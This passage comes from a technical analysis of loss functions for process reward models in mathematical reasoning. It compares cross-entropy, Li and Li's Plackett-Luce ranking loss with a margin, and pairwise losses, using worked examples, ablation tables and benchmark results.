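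Scores that fall with each step still rank every correct step above every incorrect one within a solution, because under the first-error convention, all the correct steps come first. But the decline matters when a search compares prefixes of different lengths, since a longer prefix receives a lower score even if it is sound and nearly finished.

Li and Li prove in a lemma that the two targets coincide in the limiting case where the ideal policy never makes an error from a correct prefix and never recovers from an incorrect one. The chance of success is then 1 after every correct step and 0 after every incorrect step, so cross-entropy on correctness labels estimates the Q-value without bias. The further a policy is from this limit, the more the developer's choice of target matters.

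### A sign error in a MATH500 solution

The third complaint is that incorrect steps keep high scores. Li and Li illustrate it with the same solution, which Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote for a question asking for all values of $x$ that satisfy $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$. The table gives the scores from the cross-entropy PRM.

| Step | What the solution does | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subtracts 4: $x-4=\sqrt{11-2x}$ | correct | 0.916 |
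| 2 | Squares both sides | correct | 0.882 |
| 3 | Expands: $x^2-8x+16=11-2x$ | correct | 0.848 |
| 4 | Subtracts 11: $x^2-8x+5=2x$ | incorrect | 0.628 |
| 5 | Subtracts $2x$: $x^2-10x+5=0$ | incorrect | 0.584 |
| 6 | Factors: $(x-5)(x-1)=0$ | incorrect | 0.489 |
| 7 | Answers 5 and 1 | incorrect | 0.399 |

The first error is in step 4, which loses a minus sign. The right-hand side should be $-2x$. The PRM still gives this step a 63% probability of being correct, and its scores do not drop below 0.5 until step 6, so using 0.5 as the threshold would place the first error two steps late. PQM's scores, by contrast, drop from 0.482 to 0.004 at step 4.

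The cross-entropy scores are less bad than this comparison suggests. The largest drop, 0.22, comes at step 4, and no other drop exceeds 0.10. Any threshold between 0.628 and 0.848 would classify all seven steps correctly. Li and Li are right that the error stands out poorly, but the scores contain enough information to locate it.

The loss does not favour this hesitant pattern. Incorrect steps account for about 89% of the solution's total loss, and the gradient on step 4 is 0.628, compared with −0.084 on step 1. If this solution were in the training set, training on it would mostly lower the scores of steps 4 to 7. The PRM's scores have an average cross-entropy of 0.49 per step, while PQM's scores on the same steps would have only 0.33. The model trained with cross-entropy therefore has the higher cross-entropy on this solution, which suggests that the problem is the model's fit rather than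 the training objective.

This solution also shows that it can be hard to decide how to score an incorrect step. The factorisation in step 6 does not follow from step 5, since $(x-5)(x-1)$ equals $x^2-6x+5$. But the solver would have reached $x^2-6x+5=0$ without the earlier sign error, so the second error cancels the first. The final answer is wrong because of a separate mistake: squaring both sides introduced the false root $x=1$, and the solver never checked it. Putting 1 into the right-hand side of the original equation gives 7, so the correct answer is 5 alone.

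Another solution that Li and Li print makes the same sign error and then the same false factorisation, so this was not a one-off. They trained both PRMs on the Math-Shepherd rollout labels. A rollout from step 4 could get back to the correct equation in this way, reject the false root and reach the right answer, which would be enough to give step 4 a hard label of "correct". The score of 0.628 for step 4 may therefore fit such labels better than it seems to. Settling this would take many steps, not one solution, because a score of 0.628 is well calibrated if about 63% of the steps that receive it are labelled "correct".

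### Unbalanced labels and over-crediting

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trace high scores for incorrect steps to the training data. They count 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K as correct but only 14.2% of the solutions, because one mistake makes a solution incorrect even if the steps before it are correct. They argue that cross-entropy on such data teaches a PRM to accept steps that are fluent and plausible but wrong, a tendency they call "overcredit bias". They worry that search and best-of-n selection can then favour flawed reasoning.

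If a PRM starts by predicting 0.5 for every step, the average gradient is $0.5 - 0.731 = -0.231$, so training first raises all the scores. This continues until the average score reaches 0.731, where the average gradient is zero. From then on, a step that gives the model no useful evidence about its correctness scores about 0.73 and passes a threshold of 0.5. A model that is worse at recognising errors therefore accepts more incorrect steps by default.

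Agrawal and colleagues measure the problem by comparing several models on PRMBench. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, is a rough estimate of how many standard deviations separate a model's scores for correct and incorrect steps. It assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Estimated separation |
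|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 1.18 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0.90 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 0.99 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 1.16 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used classifier, accepts almost seven in ten incorrect steps. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model used here as a judge, catches far more of them, but its estimated separation between correct and incorrect steps is nearly the same. If the normal-curve assumption is roughly right, raising the classifier's threshold until it accepted only 83% of correct steps would make it reject about 59% of incorrect ones, in line with GPT-4o. Over-crediting is also not universal, since GenPRM, which writes out its verdicts in words, rejects nearly half of the correct steps.

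Two details weaken the link between the imbalance and the 30.7% figure. The two numbers come from different data. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* introduced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on filtered rollout and judge labels rather than PRM800K. PRMBench also counts some steps as flawed that contain no mathematical error, and training a classifier to find mistakes does not teach it to reject a step that repeats something true. The Qwen model scores 52.1 on the benchmark's simplicity category, which covers faults such as redundancy, compared with 71.0 on soundness.

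On ProcessBench the same model does considerably better. It locates the error in 71% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and about 55% of those from the two olympiad-level sets, and it accepts 83% to 96% of the correct solutions across the four sets. It still misses many errors, but these numbers alone would not suggest that it accepts almost everything.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained the Qwen model further on pairs of one correct and one incorrect step, which balanced the labels. With a pointwise loss, the share of incorrect PRMBench steps it accepted fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. With a loss that compared the two steps in each pair, it fell to 61.8%. If label imbalance were the main reason the model accepted incorrect steps, balanced data should have helped the pointwise model more. The additional training may have been too short to undo the original training, but the result counts against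 imbalance as the main explanation and in favour of a difference between the losses.

### Why a good classifier is already a good ranker

The main reply to the complaint about imbalance comes from Bayes' rule. Let $b$ be the overall share of steps with the label "correct". The ideal logit of a step is then

$$\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = \log\frac{b}{1-b} + \log\frac{\Pr(\text{text}\mid\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{text}\mid\text{incorrect})}$$

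Only the first term depends on the balance of the labels, and it is the same for every step. It equals 1.00 when $b = 0.731$ and 0 when the labels are balanced. Balancing the dataset without changing which steps appear within each class therefore lowers every logit by 1.00 and leaves the ranking of the steps unchanged.

Applied to the MATH500 solution, that shift would turn the seven scores into 0.80, 0.73, 0.67, 0.38, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.5 would then classify every step correctly, although the order of the scores has not changed. The calculation is only an illustration, since Li and Li trained on Math-Shepherd data, whose balance may differ. But it shows how a PRM can appear to score incorrect steps too highly when the fault is in the default threshold. Shifting every logit by the same amount does not change how solutions are ranked if each solution's score is the minimum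 of its step scores, but it can if the score is their product.

Bipartite ranking is the problem of scoring items with positive and negative labels so that the positives rank above the negatives. The ranking error is the probability that a randomly drawn positive item scores below a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two independent items have probabilities $\rho$ and $\rho'$ of being positive. The first is the only positive one with probability $\rho(1-\rho')$, and the second with probability $\rho'(1-\rho)$. The difference is $\rho - \rho'$, so it is optimal to rank the item with the higher probability first. Cross-entropy is minimised by predicting each item's probability of being positive, so a perfectly fitted classifier is also an optimal ranker.

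Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, extends this to classifiers that are merely good. Her proof has three main steps:

1. If a classifier puts two items in the wrong order, its errors on the two must add up to at least $|\rho-\rho'|$. The excess ranking error is therefore at most the average prediction error divided by $b(1-b)$.
2. The average error is at most the square root of the average squared error.
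3. The squared error is at most half the excess cross-entropy, by the inequality given earlier.

Together these give

$$\text{excess ranking error} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,b(1-b)}\sqrt{\text{excess cross-entropy}}$$

where "excess" means the amount above the best possible value. As the cross-entropy approaches its minimum, the ranking error must approach its minimum too. Imbalance enters only through $b(1-b)$. The constant in front of the square root is 2.83 for balanced labels and 3.60 for the 73:27 split in PRM800K, so an imbalance of this size loosens the guarantee by about 27%.

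The theorem guarantees that the ranking error approaches the best possible as the excess cross-entropy approaches zero, but the guarantee is weak for a classifier far from the optimum because the bound depends on the square root of the excess. At an excess cross-entropy of 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that the ranking error is within 0.28 of the best possible with balanced labels, or within 0.36 with the split in PRM800K. Real classifiers may rank much better than the bound requires.

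Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, reach a similar conclusion for reward models that score whole responses. Developers usually train these models on human choices between two responses, with the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference between their scores. Sun and colleagues argue that someone who only wants to pick the best response does not need accurate probabilities. It is enough that the learned score $\hat r$ puts any two responses in the same order as the true reward $r$:

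$$\big(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2\big)\big(r_1 - r_2\big) > 0$$

A reward model is order consistent if it ranks candidates in the same order as the true reward. Any increasing transformation of the true reward has this property, so a model can be badly calibrated and still always select the best candidate.

Sun and colleagues then separate the pairs, label each preferred response positive and each rejected one negative, and train an ordinary classifier on the individual responses. Its logit serves as the reward. The classifier learns the probability that a response beats a typical opponent, whereas the Bradley-Terry model learns the probability that one response beats another. Sun and colleagues argue that with enough data the classifier can learn the structure that the pairwise loss imposes. Their argument concerns complete responses and human preferences, so it does not automatically apply to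 reasoning steps, but it counters the general claim that a model must compare items during training to rank them afterwards.

### Limited data, limited capacity and noisy labels

These results assume that the classifier can approximate the ideal probabilities and that the labels mean what the developer intends. In practice, training data are finite, a model of a given size can represent only some functions, and automatic labels contain many mistakes. Some of the complaints still apply under these conditions.

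A shortage of data affects both kinds of training. Li and Li trained PRMs on random portions of Math-Shepherd and used each one to select among 128 solutions that MetaMath-Mistral-7B generated for each MATH500 problem. With a single sample per problem and no PRM, MetaMath-Mistral-7B solved 24.4% of the problems.

| Share of training data | Cross-entropy | PQM |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17.8% | 19.2% |
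| 50% | 19.8% | 19.4% |
| 75% | 33.6% | 38.0% |
| 100% | 42.0% | 44.6% |

With half the data or less, both PRMs chose worse than random. PQM was the better of the two at 75%, which fits the idea that a model with a built-in order doesn't have to learn it. The sudden jump between 50% and 75% is hard to explain by the quantity of data alone, so the table better supports the claim that cross-entropy needs many labels than any estimate of how many fewer a ranking loss would need.

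Limited capacity is a more specific problem for cross-entropy. Agarwal measures excess loss against the best of all possible functions, so a model that cannot represent the ideal probabilities will always have some excess, and the version with the lowest cross-entropy may not rank best. Her ranking error also averages over all pairs of items, most of which would come from different questions, whereas best-of-n selection compares solutions to the same question. A classifier can achieve a low ranking error by recognising easy questions and still be useless for best-of-n selection.

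A crude example shows how this could happen. Suppose a PRM can use only one feature, either the difficulty of the question or a warning sign in the step itself, and 73.1% of all steps are correct. Half the steps are on easy questions, where 95% are correct, and half are on hard ones, where 51.2% are correct. The warning sign appears in 30% of steps, and 57% of those are correct, compared with 80% of the rest. Using difficulty reduces the cross-entropy to 0.446, while using the warning sign reduces it only to 0.555. A PRM trained to minimize cross-entropy would therefore use difficulty, which gives every candidate for the same question the same score. Difficulty would not reduce a loss that compared only candidates for the same question, so a PRM trained with that loss would use the warning sign.

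Large language models can use more than one feature, but the same competition for capacity could occur in them in a milder form. Agrawal and colleagues describe a case where a correct step scores 0.85 and a nearly identical step with an arithmetic slip scores 0.80. The order is right, but cross-entropy pushes the second score down with a force of 0.80 and the first up with a force of 0.15. If the model represents the two steps in almost the same way, the stronger push may also lower the score of the correct step and of others like it. A model with enough capacity would learn to tell the two steps apart, but for a smaller one, the complaint that cross-entropy gives too little weight to comparisons is justified.

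Label noise that affects all steps equally does not change their ideal order. If annotators mark a fraction $u$ of incorrect steps as correct and a fraction $v$ of correct steps as incorrect, the classifier's target becomes $u + (1-u-v)\rho$, which still increases with $\rho$ as long as $u+v$ is less than 1. The noise does move the scores closer together, so small differences become harder to learn and the threshold may need to change.

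Rollout labels have a different kind of noise, because their errors depend on how hard the question is for the policy. With eight rollouts, a flawed prefix with a 10% chance of success per rollout is more likely to be labeled "correct" than a flawless one with a 5% chance (57% against 34%), so a classifier that fitted these labels perfectly would rank the flawed prefix higher. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are less reliable when two items are close in quality, but never worse than chance. That assumption fails here for correctness, because when the two prefixes receive different labels, the flawed one has the better label 72% of the time. Any ranking loss that takes its pairs from the same labels has the same problem.

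The first-error convention makes the problem worse. In the automatic pipeline that Li and Li describe, once all the rollouts from a step fail, every later step also counts as incorrect. In a flawless solution to a hard problem, the chance of success per rollout might rise from 0.2 after the first step to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 after the next three. With eight rollouts per step, the probability that a step is still labelled "correct" is 0.83 for the first step and 0.78 for each of the other three, so the labels become less favourable as the solution gets closer to the right answer. The complaint about falling scores therefore applies even to a PRM that fits these labels perfectly, because part of the decline comes from failed rollouts rather than doubt about the reasoning.

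## The comparative loss for ranking the steps of a solution

Li and Li's theorem about an ideal policy puts all the steps of a solution in order. Q-values rise along the correct steps, fall along the incorrect ones, and are far lower for every incorrect step than for the question itself. Li and Li train PQM with a loss that is small when the model's scores follow this order. They start from the Plackett-Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings, and add a fixed gap between correct and incorrect steps. In their experiments, the gap seems to matter more than the rest of the order.

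### The Plackett-Luce model

Luce and Plackett extended the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer rankings, a history that Tran, Phung and Venkatesh (2018), in *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank*, trace in their review of ranking methods. The model builds a ranking in stages. It picks the first item from the whole set, with probability proportional to each item's worth, then picks the second from what remains, and so on. If item $i$ has score $r_i$ and its worth is $e^{r_i}$, the probability of the ranking $1, 2, \dots, K$ is

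$$\Pr(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

The denominator loses one item at each stage, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as sequential elimination. Take three items with scores 2, 1 and 0. The model places the item with score 2 first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e+1) \approx 0.67$ and then the item with score 1 second with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$, so the ranking from highest to lowest score has probability 0.49. The reverse ranking has probability 0.02.

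*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that with two items the formula reduces to $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, the Bradley-Terry model. To train on a known ranking, a developer minimises the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score multiplies each numerator and denominator by the same factor.

### The theoretical loss and the margin

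Let $c_1, c_2, \dots$ be the correct steps of a solution in order of appearance, $w_1, w_2, \dots$ the incorrect ones, and $C$ and $W$ the two sets. $Q$ now stands for the score that the model outputs. Li and Li write the loss that follows from their theorem as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{theorem}} = -\frac{1}{H}\left[\sum_{t=2}^{|W|}\log\frac{e^{Q_{w_t}}}{\sum_{q=1}^{t}e^{Q_{w_q}}}+\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{Q_{c_q}}+\sum_{w\in W}e^{Q_w+\zeta}}\right]$$

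The second sum covers the upper part of the ranking. Its last term compares the final correct step with everything else in the solution. The term before it drops that step and compares the next correct step down with what remains, and so on down to $t=0$. The item at $t=0$ is the anchor $c_0$, an extra item that stands for the question before any step. The anchor must rank above all the incorrect steps and below every correct one.

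The first sum ranks the incorrect steps among themselves, but the printed formula does not match the theorem. Each numerator belongs to a later incorrect step than the others in its denominator, so the loss falls when later incorrect steps score higher, but under the theorem they score lower. The formula would be right if the incorrect steps were numbered backwards, with $w_1$ as the last, so this may be only a slip in notation.

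Li and Li add the margin $\zeta$ because the plain Plackett-Luce loss is already small once the order is right, whereas their theorem implies a wide gap between correct and incorrect steps. For a single comparison in which the better item leads by $g$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{\zeta-g})$. When the lead is 3, the loss is 0.05 without a margin but 1.31 with a margin of 4, so training with the margin continues to widen the gap. The theorem does not specify the size of the gap. Li and Li chose $\zeta$ by experiment and use the same value for every question and every incorrect step.

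### The practical loss and the anchor

For their main experiments, Li and Li dropped the first sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{Q_{c_q}}+\sum_{w\in W}e^{Q_w+\zeta}}$$

The loss leaves the order of the incorrect steps open because the Math-Shepherd labels after the first error are unchecked, which makes that order unreliable. This is sound within the Plackett-Luce model because the probabilities of all possible orders of the incorrect steps add up to 1. With $\zeta = 0$, the remaining terms therefore give exactly the probability that the correct steps rank first, in the required order. Tran and colleagues work on a related problem in web search, where many documents share a rating. They rank whole groups of tied items instead of ordering the items within each group.

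Li and Li set the anchor's score $Q_0$ to 0 "to simplify the computation", but this choice does more than save effort. Without an anchor, a solution with no correct steps would contain nothing to compare its incorrect steps with, and the general level of the scores in any solution would be arbitrary. With it, training pushes correct steps above 0 and incorrect steps below $-\zeta$. (For a solution that is wrong from its first step, $|C|$ is 0 and the printed formula divides by zero, so any implementation needs another constant there.)

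In the theory, however, $Q_0$ is the logit of the chance of answering the question correctly, which depends on the question. Fixing it at 0 assumes a 50% chance for every question. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, argue that scores from such a loss are hard to compare across solutions. They propose a model that predicts the probability of a first error at each step, given that the earlier steps were sound, so that its scores have the same meaning in every solution. When they pooled solutions to different questions and sorted them by score, their model concentrated the correct ones near the top better than their baselines did. The objection is weaker for best-of-n selection, which compares only solutions to the same question and so needs a common reference level only within each question.

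The practical loss is close to cross-entropy, as a solution with a single step shows. Apart from the constant in front, the loss is $-\log\sigma(Q)$ if the step is correct and $-\log(1-\sigma(Q+\zeta))$ if it is incorrect. At $\zeta=0$ these are the two terms of ordinary cross-entropy. The table gives the score that minimises the expected loss when the step has probability $\rho$ of being labelled "correct".

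| $\rho$ | Ideal score, margin 0 | Ideal score, margin 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | −6.08 |

The margin stretches the scale, mostly at the lower end, but the ideal score still rises with $\rho$. In this simple case, a perfectly fitted model would therefore rank steps the same way at any margin, so any benefit from the margin would have to come from how it affects the training of an imperfect model.

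### An order inferred from hard labels

PQM trains on hard labels only. Neither formula uses a measured Q-value or the share of rollouts that succeeded. The labels mark which steps are correct, and the loss ranks the correct steps by their position in the text. If Beth's second step merely repeats the question but is labeled "correct", the loss requires it to score higher than the first step.

Rollouts also yield soft labels, so Li and Li could have trained on measured values. *SCOPE* (2025), for example, derives both hard and soft labels from the same estimates. Li and Li instead use their theorem to supply the information that hard labels lack. This avoids the noise in soft labels, but the theorem gives only an order. The only magnitude in the formula is $\zeta$, which the developer picks, although *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), which uses the ranking loss as one of three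 training objectives, describes it as focusing on the magnitude of the gaps between Q-values.

Li and Li also write that their loss "can achieve unbiased estimation", unlike methods that estimate Q-values by search. That claim is hard to accept for the Q-values themselves, because changing $\zeta$ from 2 to 8 changes the scores of incorrect steps but not the policy's actual chance of success.

Because the ranking orders correct steps by position, the model can also reduce the loss easily by raising the score a little with each step until one looks wrong. A model that only counted steps would satisfy every comparison between correct steps without learning anything about which solution to choose.

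### A worked calculation

Suppose a solution has two correct steps with scores of 1 and 2, followed by an incorrect step with a score of −3. These scores are already in the right order, but with a margin of 4, the incorrect step contributes $e^{-3+4} = e \approx 2.72$ to each denominator.

| Item that should win | Numerator | Denominator | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, score 0 | 1 | 1 + 2.72 = 3.72 | 1.31 |
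| First correct step, score 1 | 2.72 | 1 + 2.72 + 2.72 = 6.44 | 0.86 |
| Second correct step, score 2 | 7.39 | 1 + 2.72 + 7.39 + 2.72 = 13.83 | 0.63 |

The three losses add up to 2.80, and dividing by the two correct steps gives 1.40. With no margin, the incorrect step contributes only $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ to each denominator, and the loss is 0.39.

If the incorrect step were removed, the loss would be 0.36. So without a margin, about 92% of the loss comes from spacing out the anchor and the two correct steps. A margin of 4 reduces that share to about 26%.

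The gradient shows which scores training would move. Let $p_{t,k}$ be item $k$'s share of the denominator in term $t$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q_w} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}p_{t,w} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q_{c_k}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\Big[-(1-p_{k,k})+\sum_{t>k}p_{t,k}\Big]$$

An incorrect step appears only in denominators, so every term pushes its score down. A correct step gets an upward push from its own term and a downward push from the term of each later correct step. The anchor has a fixed score and cannot move. For the three steps in the example, the net pushes are:

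| Step | Margin 0 | Margin 4 | Margin 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct step, score 1 | up 0.02 | up 0.19 | up 0.50 |
| Second correct step, score 2 | up 0.17 | up 0.23 | up 0.50 |
| Incorrect step, score −3 | down 0.03 | down 0.67 | down 1.50 |

Without a margin, the largest gradient is on the second correct step's score, which training raises further above the first's. A margin of 4 makes the gradient on the incorrect step's score about 20 times larger. At a margin of 16, the incorrect step's term dominates every denominator, so both correct steps get the same gradient and the loss no longer favours the later one. Li and Li likewise attribute the poor results of very large margins to the gap between correct and incorrect steps outweighing the order among correct steps.

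The downward pushes can also outweigh the upward ones for a correct step. In a flawless seven-step solution whose steps all score 0, the first step gets an upward push of 0.50 and downward pushes totaling 1.22, before the division by $|C|$. The second step gets 0.67 upward and 0.88 downward, and the upward push is larger only from the third step on. Training on this solution would at first lower the scores of the first two steps below the anchor, even though both are correct and the loss is meant to put them above it. With cross-entropy, a "correct" label on a step never lowers that step's score.

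### Ablations on MATH500

Li and Li tested several margins and two other ways of treating incorrect steps. In one version, they also ranked the incorrect steps, using the theoretical loss. In the other, they kept only the first incorrect step in the denominators. Each cell of the table gives the percentages of MATH500 problems solved with best-of-128 selection, for solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, MuggleMath-13B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct in that order. A single random sample from these policies solves 24.4%, 18.4% and 37.4%.

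| Margin | Practical loss | Incorrect steps ranked too | First error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4 / 28.0 / 46.6 | 33.0 / 26.2 / 37.4 | 38.4 / 35.2 / 46.0 |
| 2 | 43.8 / 37.4 / 50.4 | 38.0 / 32.0 / 48.6 | 38.4 / 35.2 / 46.0 |
| 4 | 44.6 / 37.4 / 48.2 | 40.2 / 34.8 / 46.0 | 40.8 / 38.6 / 49.8 |
| 8 | 44.6 / 38.8 / 46.0 | 35.6 / 32.6 / 37.4 | 41.0 / 37.6 / 50.8 |
| 16 | 39.2 / 35.0 / 39.0 | 38.0 / 32.6 / 44.2 | not reported |

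With 500 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points. Margins of 2, 4 and 8 are therefore hard to tell apart with the practical loss, but 0 and 16 are clearly worse for most policies. In beam search on MATH500 with another policy, Eurus-7b-sft, accuracy varied less with the margin. It was 26.4% at a margin of 1, 28.8% at 4 and 25.6% at 16. Li and Li tuned the margin on the same MATH500 problems they used for their main comparison, so picking the best margin for each policy would overstate the gain from ranking.

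Ranking the incorrect steps as well lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons at equal margins. Li and Li blame noise in the labels after the first error, which is plausible because a step that follows soundly from a wrong premise is no worse than the step before it. The formula could also explain the drop. If the code followed it as printed, the experiment rewarded the reverse of the theorem's order. The two losses are also weighted differently, since one divides by the number of all steps and the other by the number of correct steps. The result supports the practical loss over this alternative, but it is weak evidence about whether ranking incorrect steps in their true order would help.

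Using only the first error lowered the results for MetaMath-Mistral-7B by about four to five points, while the effect on the other two policies was positive at some margins and negative at others. Li and Li conclude that the later incorrect steps are of limited use. However, four incorrect steps with equal scores add as much to a denominator as one step with a margin larger by $\log 4 \approx 1.4$, so removing three of them also shrinks the effective margin. That may be why the first-error version does worse at a margin of 2 than at 4 or 8. Its results for margins 0 and 2 are identical for every policy and every number of samples, which suggests a copying error, so it is unclear from them whether this version needs a margin at all.

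### How much comes from the margin?

The practical loss without a margin still contains the anchor and the full order of the correct steps. If that order were the main source of PQM's advantage, this version should beat cross-entropy. The next table compares the two losses at best-of-128.

| Policy | Cross-entropy | Ranking, margin 0 | Ranking, margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 42.0 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
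| MuggleMath-13B | 37.0 | 28.0 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 39.8 | 46.6 | 48.2 |

The cross-entropy figures come from the main experiments, which used all 440,000 training solutions, while the ablations used the 390,000 shorter than 512 tokens. This difference is unlikely to explain gaps of six to nine points, because PQM with a margin of 4 scored 44.6, 39.0 and 47.8 when trained on the full set, within two points of its results when trained on the smaller one.

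For the first two policies, the ranking loss without a margin does worse than cross-entropy, and adding the margin more than makes up the difference. This fits the worked calculation, where the loss without a margin mostly spaced out correct steps. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, however, the ranking loss leads by 6.8 points without a margin, and a margin of 4 adds only 1.6. Much of that lead comes from a decline in the cross-entropy PRM, which falls from 43.6% with 8 samples to 39.8% with 128. The ranking loss without a margin rises from 44.6% to 46.6% over the same range, so it leads by only one point with 8 samples.

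These experiments cannot fully separate the effect of the margin from that of the order among correct steps, because every version of the ranking loss includes that order. A cleaner test would keep the margin but compare each correct step only with the incorrect steps and the anchor. Another would add the margin to cross-entropy by scoring incorrect steps with $\sigma(Q+\zeta)$, as in the one-step case above. If either loss matched PQM, the order among correct steps would be unnecessary. The results at a margin of 16, where the order has almost no influence, suggest the order may be useful, but such a large margin also distorts training in other ways. For example, the incorrect step in the worked example still gets the maximum push when its score is already −3.

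### The sign error again

In the MATH500 solution that loses a minus sign at step 4, PQM's raw score falls from −0.070 at step 3 to −5.445 at step 4, and the remaining steps score −5.493, −6.164 and −6.811. The margin is designed to produce this wide gap between steps 3 and 4. The later scores also follow the theorem's order, although the practical loss does not require it.

The sigmoid of −5.445 is 0.004, which Li and Li present as an estimated probability of reaching the right answer. When the loss includes a margin, the sigmoid of the score can't be read as that probability. In the one-step case with a margin of 4, a step with a 10% chance of being labeled "correct" has an ideal score of −6.08, whose sigmoid is only 0.2%.

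The three correct steps score −0.308, −0.053 and −0.070. The loss requires all three to score above the anchor, but they score below it. The third should also score higher than the second, but it scores slightly lower. Li and Li print other solutions with larger violations of this order. One solves the same equation correctly, rejects the false root and answers 5. Its seven steps score −0.25, −0.01, −0.02, 0.08, 0.16, −0.44 and −1.41. Another correctly finds the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, with scores of −0.54, −0.30, −0.27, −0.33 and −1.60. In both solutions, the last step should have the highest score but has the lowest.

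A classifier's scores would fall in much the same way. PQM seems to have learned to separate correct from incorrect steps far better than it has learned to order the correct ones. Even so, it does not always separate them. In a third attempt at the equation, the solver expands the square incorrectly, and PQM gives that step −1.28, higher than its score for the correct final step in the successful solution.

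A sharper drop at the first error should help most when the task is to find that error. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares both losses on the same kind of rollout labels. The ranking loss raised the ProcessBench score from 27.7 to 37.9, but accuracy at selecting MATH500 solutions fell from 45.4% to 44.0%.

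## Pairwise losses over alternative next steps

PQM's loss compares steps at different positions in one solution. Developers can also train the PRM to score the better of two candidate steps higher when both follow the same prefix. Anything the two candidates share, including the difficulty of the question, doesn't affect the comparison. This helps when the shared part is hard to predict, but the scores of steps from different prefixes aren't on a common scale.

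The word "pairwise" can also describe losses that do not compare alternative next steps. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, for instance, uses "pairwise ranking loss" for Li and Li's loss, which ranks the steps of a single solution.

### The loss and what cancels

Let $s$ be a prefix, $a^+$ and $a^-$ the better and worse of two candidate next steps, and $r(s,a)$ the PRM's score. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is

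$$\ell = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-)$$

Training pushes the better step's score up and the worse step's score down, each with a gradient of magnitude $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the better step's score minus the worse step's. The magnitude is 0.5 when the scores tie, 0.12 when the better step leads by 2, and 0.88 when it trails by 2.

Now split the score into a part that depends only on the prefix and a part that also depends on the candidate, $r(s,a) = b(s) + h(s,a)$. The first part cancels:

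$$m = h(s,a^+) - h(s,a^-)$$

The term $b(s)$ covers the difficulty of the question, the number of steps so far and any earlier mistakes. Suppose that after the first line of Beth's solution, one candidate step gives a dozen as 12 and the other gives it as 10. If the PRM adds 3 points to both because the question looks easy, the pairwise loss stays the same. A small classifier can lower its cross-entropy by recognising easy questions, but doing so does not lower the pairwise loss.

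Comparing steps within a single solution cancels fewer shared terms than comparing alternative next steps. PQM compares steps that share a question, so a constant for the question would cancel between them, though not between a step and the anchor, which Li and Li fix at 0. But each step has a different prefix, and a later step may have a higher Q-value only because less work remains. For two candidates after the same prefix, Q-values and advantages give the same order, so the choice between those two targets does not matter.

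The pairwise loss is also closer to cross-entropy than it looks. Suppose the two candidates have probabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ of being labelled "correct", the labels are independent, and the developer keeps only pairs with different labels. The odds that the first candidate is the correct one are then $\rho_1(1-\rho_2)$ to $\rho_2(1-\rho_1)$. The ideal score difference is the logarithm of those odds:

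$$m^* = \log\frac{\rho_1}{1-\rho_1} - \log\frac{\rho_2}{1-\rho_2}$$

This is exactly the difference between the logits of an ideal classifier. With $\rho_1 = 0.9$ and $\rho_2 = 0.6$, both losses give a gap of 1.79. With unlimited data and capacity, the two losses would rank alternative steps identically, so any advantage of training on pairs must come from its effect on an imperfect model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which trained models on pairs of whole responses, acknowledged that for binary correctness it would be better to predict whether each example is correct.

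The classifier also learns $b(s)$, which the pairwise loss leaves undetermined. Suppose Beth's solver has taken a dozen to be 10, and the next candidates are 80 / 16 = 5 and 80 / 16 = 4. Both lead to a wrong answer, but the pairwise loss doesn't stop the first from scoring higher than the correct final step of another solution. First-error labels mark both candidates as incorrect, and rollouts from both would usually fail, so most datasets contain no pairs of this kind. The scores after an error then depend on how the model generalises and on any earlier training.

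### Pairs from rollouts

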